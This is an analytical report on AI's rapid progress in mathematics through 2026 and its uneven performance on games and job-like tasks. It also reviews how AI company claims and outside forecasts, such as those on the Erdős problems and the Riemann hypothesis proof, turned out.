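The researchers also gave the models an experienced player's strategic and tactical advice, which comes close to directly testing Wang's claim that know-how is what AI lacks. With this advice, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives and stayed far below the expert's 20. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Ou and Burnham concluded that AI was still fairly limited by the kinds of material it had trained on.

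That conclusion was soon outdated. Astra, released two months later, got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises his reports. The best human player in the experiment had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players avoid much of the game, and Epoch AI wanted to measure broad learning.

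Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that leading models average above the median human and sometimes match the best. They have also begun to improve with practice. Around July, practice made no difference to their scores or lowered them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one version of the test with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

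Models improved quickly at another card game in the same period. Ou and Chen (2026) report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that a few months before October, leading models could barely win. By October, they won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

Fast progress in 2026 therefore extended beyond mathematics and code. But games also have clear rules and a definite score, and allow retries without penalty, so these results support Yudkowsky's prediction more than Wang's. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they had also begun to train models on similar games.

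### Long tasks from real jobs

The latest models do much worse on job-like tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its general index.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published a broader test called GDPx in November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and models have up to eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 97.6% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, scored 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

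SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Astra comes first when the three fields where the filters were active are excluded. But the filters don't explain the scores of zero in law and finance.

Wang could reply that these failures come from plumbing and know-how. In the finance tasks, for instance, a model has to find the right information among thousands of files. That may be true, but he could explain almost any failure this way, which makes his claim about intelligence hard to test. This explanation also doesn't show how long the gaps will take to close.

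The low GDPx scores are also weak evidence of how fast AI will improve. FrontierMath scores started below 2% and approached 100% within two years, and GDPx scores could rise similarly fast.

Understanding what someone wants is another skill that mathematics hardly tests, because the problem states exactly what to prove. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user asked for. This is one writer's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

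### Unevenness within mathematics

Even in mathematics, only some work is easy to check. Lean can check a proof of a stated conjecture, but no program can check whether a question was worth asking, whether a theory is useful or whether an explanation makes sense to a reader.

AI's best results are almost all of the first kind. A computer can print true statements such as 1,001 + 1,002 = 2,003 forever without adding anything to mathematics. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that AI could similarly generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that lead nowhere, and that judgment about which results matter will become scarcer than proofs.

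New theories and conjectures often come from failed attempts to settle old ones. If AI settles the old questions without that struggle, mathematicians may run short of good new questions, according to Defector. Terence Tao compared the Riemann proof to strip-mining and said "We've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the proof doesn't answer "why?", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports.

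In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and define a proof as something that gives people understanding. By that definition, AI hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis. The definition affects whether we call the result a proof, but not whether the hypothesis is true. It is still useful for measuring progress, because counts of solved problems don't show whether people understand the solutions.

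According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs, which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". AI may speed up this work too, as Claude did when it helped shorten the Riemann proof.

This unevenness supports the feedback argument, because a model that writes a brilliant proof and a bad explanation has the same mathematical knowledge in both cases. But the unevenness also depends partly on what people measure. Although First Proof's referees grade how clearly AI writes, no established benchmark tracks how well it chooses questions or builds theories, so progress in those skills could be slow or just hard to see.

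#### Daniel Litt's case

Daniel Litt made an early case for lasting unevenness in July 2025, in the comment comparing Olympiad problems with research (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. The obstacles he listed included planning, unclear rewards, consistency and a lack of training data. In January 2026 he discussed the unevenness at length on an Epoch AI podcast, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (2026), including what AI still lacked before it might have a chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem.

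Ten months later, AI had helped solve the most famous one. Litt also lost an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026.

He had underestimated how good AI would soon be at what it does best, but ability can be very high in some areas and still be uneven. By late November, AI had a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks. Also, "a long time" has not passed yet.

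Litt had said that many of the same obstacles stop AI from doing other jobs. If AI has overcome them in mathematics, his argument is a reason to expect progress in those jobs too. However, the Riemann proof may have avoided some of the obstacles, since Levent Alpöge did much of the early planning and Lean made the reward clear.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test of transfer would be to take two copies of one model, train one further on mathematics alone, and give both the same tasks in law, biology and finance. If the trained copy did better, the extra mathematics training would be the cause. None of the comparisons above isolates the cause like this, and only the AI companies could run the test on their best models.

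Outsiders can track this with GDPx, which SemiAnalysis plans to update every three to six months. If new models keep breaking records in mathematics while their scores in law and finance barely move, that would be evidence against transfer from mathematics to those fields. A rapid rise in those scores would be harder to interpret, because the GDPx tasks come from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies. The companies could buy similar tasks and train on them directly.

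Tests in experimental science can be slow and expensive, so it matters how much a model can learn from a few of them. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measures something similar by counting the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar environment. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Similarly, a laboratory could have a model and a team of scientists each choose experiments on the same question, then count how many each needs to reach the right answer.

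Within mathematics, experts could rank research questions without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed them. Several years later, they could check which questions other mathematicians had taken up.

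## How have lab leaders' claims and other forecasts turned out?

Outside checks have mostly confirmed AI companies' claims about what their models had already done in mathematics, with one embarrassing exception. The companies' predictions have a mixed record. Mathematicians and forecasters outside the companies have often made larger errors, nearly always by underestimating the pace of progress.

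### The Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

The exception was a series of posts on X in mid-October 2025 about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said they had all been open for decades.

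Of the two statements, only Sellke's was accurate. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved the ten problems. Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied "This is embarrassing". Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised.

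The phrase "found solutions" caused part of the trouble, because it can mean working out a proof or looking one up. The Decoder criticised Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI for using it even though he knew what the model had done. Hassabis was right about the mistake, though he runs a competitor and had his own reasons to welcome it.

Bloom thought the literature search was impressive enough without the exaggeration. Terence Tao considered such searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, especially where the relevant papers are scattered or use inconsistent terminology.

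The blunder was good evidence that OpenAI's staff had been careless, but poor evidence about what the next models would do. Some critics read too much into it, including Olson (2025), who took it as a sign in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". By January 2026, Tao's list already included eight Erdős problems on which he credited AI with autonomous progress. According to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he said in a public conversation with OpenAI's Mark Chen in March that AI tools had solved perhaps 20 or 30 with fairly little human supervision.

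Tao added that AI had not really helped with the Erdős problems that mathematicians had worked on hard. That changed on 20 May, when OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which was more important than most of the problems on the list. Seven months earlier, the company had falsely claimed ten solutions.

### Eight claims from AI companies

The eight claims below are specific enough to check. They are not a random sample, so the share that came true doesn't show how often AI companies are right. The oldest come from a podcast with the founders of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, and are quoted in the notes titled *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*. The newsletter writer Alberto quotes the remarks by OpenAI's Noam Brown.

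| Date and speaker | Claim | Public evidence at the time | What followed | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024, Harmonic's founders | AI might win the IMO in 2024, solve Navier–Stokes in 2026 and prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2029 | No AI had reached IMO gold | IMO gold in 2025; one case of Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | Future |
| July 2025, Demis Hassabis | Google had the first official gold-level IMO grade for an AI | IMO graders had marked the proofs | The grade still stands | Level |
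| October 2025, Kevin Weil | GPT-5 found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems | Bloom's website listed them as open | Weil deleted the post | Level |
| January 2026, Dario Amodei | In three years AI went from struggling with arithmetic to starting on unsolved problems; it could pass people at nearly everything within a few more | Autonomous progress on eight Erdős problems | AI solved famous problems, but the best score on GDPx's job-like tasks was 12% in November | Speed and future |
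| March 2026, Mark Chen | OpenAI's models went from about IMO bronze to gold within a year, and human-written benchmarks had run out | OpenAI's own claim of 35 IMO points; a record of 31% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 | Tier 4 was close to saturated by September | Speed and level |
| 2026, Sébastien Bubeck | OpenAI's models had produced more than ten new solutions worth publishing, and the pace was picking up | Solutions to Erdős problems, many of them obscure | OpenAI claimed hundreds more results | Level and acceleration |
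| August 2026, Noam Brown | Astra had not "solved math" and had failed at other major problems | Ten results that OpenAI had selected | A newer model produced the Navier–Stokes result in September | Level |
| November 2026, Levent Alpöge | He and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean code | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day | Level |

Claims about AI's level of mathematical ability have held up best, as long as someone outside the company had checked the result or soon could. IMO graders had already marked Google's proofs when Hassabis spoke, and anyone with a large enough computer could test Alpöge's result. Weil also made a claim about level, but he posted it before asking the one person who could easily have corrected it.

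Brown's statement is unusual because he listed what his company's model couldn't do. He said Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. OpenAI's later results don't contradict him, since almost all of them answer stated questions.

Chen's claim about speed is better than most such claims because it compares results on the same kind of exam. But the model that reached gold was unreleased, and public models were well behind it. His claim that human-written benchmarks had "run out" was nearly right for school competitions, which he had just mentioned, as models had saturated the AIME by May. If he also meant research-level tests, he was about six months early, because the best model still failed more than two-thirds of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

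Amodei's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it depends on the exponential continuing. If AI falls short, he can say that the exponential stopped. He also gave a timeframe of "a few years" in January 2026, and that time hasn't passed yet. Alexandr Wang's argument in November that mathematical ability will carry over to nearly every other field is also hard to prove wrong, because he sets no date.

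Bubeck's claim about the pace has the least support. He could cite more results than in October 2025, but OpenAI had also given its models more problems. None of the eight speakers offered a measurement of acceleration.

Harmonic's founders predicted success a year too early on the IMO and three years too late on the Riemann hypothesis. They seem to have got Navier–Stokes exactly right, but this may have been luck. Moments earlier they had guessed 2028 or 2029 for the first Millennium Prize problem, and someone who makes several guesses has a good chance of getting one right. OpenAI's September result also covers only the version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI, but the Riemann proof overshadowed it the same day.

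### Outsiders who expected slower progress

In a 2026 interview, according to The Decoder, Bubeck recalled a conference eighteen months earlier at which 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought scaled-up language models could never solve open research problems. If that is what they thought, they were soon proved wrong.

But the only source for the poll is an OpenAI researcher's memory, and he didn't give the exact question. Someone asked in 2024 might have taken "scaled-up" to mean a larger version of the chatbots of the day. The models that later solved open problems were also trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so a mathematician could have been right that size alone wouldn't be enough. "Open research problems" is vague too, since some had stayed open only because nobody had tried them.

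Experts also underestimated AI on benchmarks. In 2024 Tao expected FrontierMath's problems to need human expertise in the near term, but within a year models working alone had solved more than a quarter of Tiers 1 to 3. The MathArena team's warning about saturated contests was more accurate, but the team was only extending a steep trend by one year, which is much easier than forecasting progress in research mathematics.

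#### Daniel Litt's revisions

Daniel Litt is a good case to study because he made bets, gave odds and said when he had changed his mind. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that builds training environments for AI. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts, mathematics papers as good as the best few of 2025. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets the limit at $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning.

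Four months later, after AI's first gold-level scores at the IMO, he said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Read literally, as a claim about the evidence available in July 2025, this is defensible. Solving five contest problems was weak evidence that AI would prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics sixteen months later. In the same comment, as Willison quotes it, he allowed that companies might soon remove, or might already have removed, the obstacles to AI research in mathematics. Even so, he was cautioning readers against inferring too much from recent progress, when most of them were probably inferring too little.

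In January 2026 Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that IMO gold was a good baseline for what AI could do. By February he expected to lose the bet with Besiroglu. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had misjudged "the capabilities of existing models, let alone near-future models". He could at the time have checked what existing models could do. He thought the misjudgment had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content. In April, traders on the prediction market Manifold put his chance of losing at 63%.

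By September Litt, a sceptic, was impressed by the unit-distance result but thought that models still struggled with intuition, building theories and choosing the right questions (Li and Litt, 2026, *Daniel Litt*). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had said something similar about Astra a month earlier. The Riemann proof doesn't settle whether models can do these things, because Alpöge chose the problem and much of the approach.

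#### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Traders on a small Manifold market | 86% chance of no proof by 2028 |
| February 2026 | Traders on the same market | 75% chance of no proof by 2028 |
| March 2026 | Traders on another Manifold market | 3% chance that OpenAI would publish the first proof before 2027 |
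| July 2026 | Forecasters on Metaculus | A proof in the 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | Perhaps 2050 |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters | 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year |
| November 2026, just before the proof | Forecasters on Metaculus | A proof in 2035 |

Some of these forecasts are less wrong than they look. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires a peer-reviewed proof in a prestigious journal, so it could still resolve to "no proof" if publication takes too long. Traders had also put only a few hundred units of play money into it. The traders who doubted OpenAI in another Manifold market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, were apparently right, because someone at Anthropic found a proof first.

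The superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute are people with strong records on earlier questions. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate. The rows of the table mostly concern one event, so they aren't seven separate failures. Anyone who thought that event unlikely in 2026 would have got several rows wrong at once.

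Tao's estimate is more puzzling because he gave it in mid-October, ten days after OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker statement, the zeros of the zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, while under the full hypothesis they all lie on its centre line. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the weaker result "a colossal shock" and the full one "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. So even after seeing the weaker result, an expert had reason to think that a proof of the full hypothesis was far away.

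Reports of Tao's estimate also differ. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he said people and AI might solve the problem "by 2050", which a solution in 2026 would satisfy. Zvi reproduces a list of failed predictions in which Tao says the problem needs something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050".

Tao had made a much better forecast a year earlier. In late 2025 he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and solve a great many, including a few famous ones. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and it published results on 372. Tao was right about the method and somewhat too optimistic about the number of solutions, but this large-scale attempt came sooner than he expected. Apparently it was easier to predict what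 AI would do to mathematics as a whole than when it would solve one particular problem.

AI was no better at forecasting its own progress. Zvi reports that when Claude was asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". In a later answer, Claude gave its main mistake as failing to consider why someone was asking.

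One person did get the date right. In July an X user called Myk posted a story set on 21 November 2026, the day after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared and the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. The story also has someone overturn Gödel's theorem in February 2027, so it seems to have been a joke. So many people post about AI and mathematics that one of them was fairly likely to land near the right day by chance.

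#### Moving the test

Some sceptics avoid being wrong by changing what would convince them. Aaronson says that twenty years ago, even his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He complains that people who set a test now replace it with a harder one as soon as AI passes it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who named a test and then abandoned it, but not of Litt, who had bet money on his.

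Others deny the results. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a woman who describes herself as a physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. According to Singal in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, she kept making the claim after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof, and accounts with large followings spread her posts.

### Why company statements can inform or mislead

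Staff at AI companies see results before anyone else. Alpöge finished his proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November, four days before he told the public, while forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in 2035. Mint's *Why should we care that AI is suddenly insanely good at math?* reports that OpenAI invited mathematicians to its offices in August 2026 for a meeting that began from the assumption that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. Within weeks the company had its Navier–Stokes result, though an outsider could have taken the assumption for marketing when the meeting was held. By then Timothy Gowers had also told Mint that he didn't want to say it was all over for human mathematicians, "but I certainly don't want to say it's not all over".

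The same early access makes the companies' claims hard to check. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so they see only the results a company chooses to announce. Brown's admission of failures was useful, but even that didn't include a number.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave much more detail about a failure, describing how an unreleased version of Claude had tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried more than 600 approaches, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. When an Anthropic employee encouraged it to take a leap of faith, it replied, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder." The attempt did produce progress on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed that progress by a more intuitive method and extended it. Anthropic might not have published the failure if it had not led to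 this progress.

A reader of that account could reasonably have concluded that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach for the time being. Three months later Alpöge had his proof, using an internal version of Claude and his own ideas about where to start. An honest report of failure is good evidence of what one model could do on one day, but it is a poor guide to how long the next success will take.

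The financial stakes are another reason for caution. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the largest stock market debut in history, and Alpöge announced his proof the next day. He called the timing "horrible" but wrote that he "just could not live" if he waited longer, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. He had messaged Amodei the Sunday before to ask about making the proof public. He also said the "obvious cynical view" of the timing was false, according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*. Anthropic declined to comment.

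The announcement came on the second day of trading, too late to raise more money from the share sale, which slightly favours Alpöge's account. But good news at that point can still help the share price. Neither point affects whether the proof is correct. The commercial interest gives more reason for caution about Alpöge's praise of Claude, which is his employer's product.

Many earlier forecasts were too slow, but forecasters may now expect progress to come too fast. The P versus NP problem, another Millennium Prize problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Zvi reports that, within about a week of the Riemann announcement, traders on real-money markets raised the chance of a resolution before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. They put the chance of a verified answer in the next 37 days at 16%. Zvi, who expects fast progress, thought 5%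 had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. The Riemann proof is a reason to raise the estimate, but nobody knows how much harder P versus NP is, or whether AI is close to a solution.
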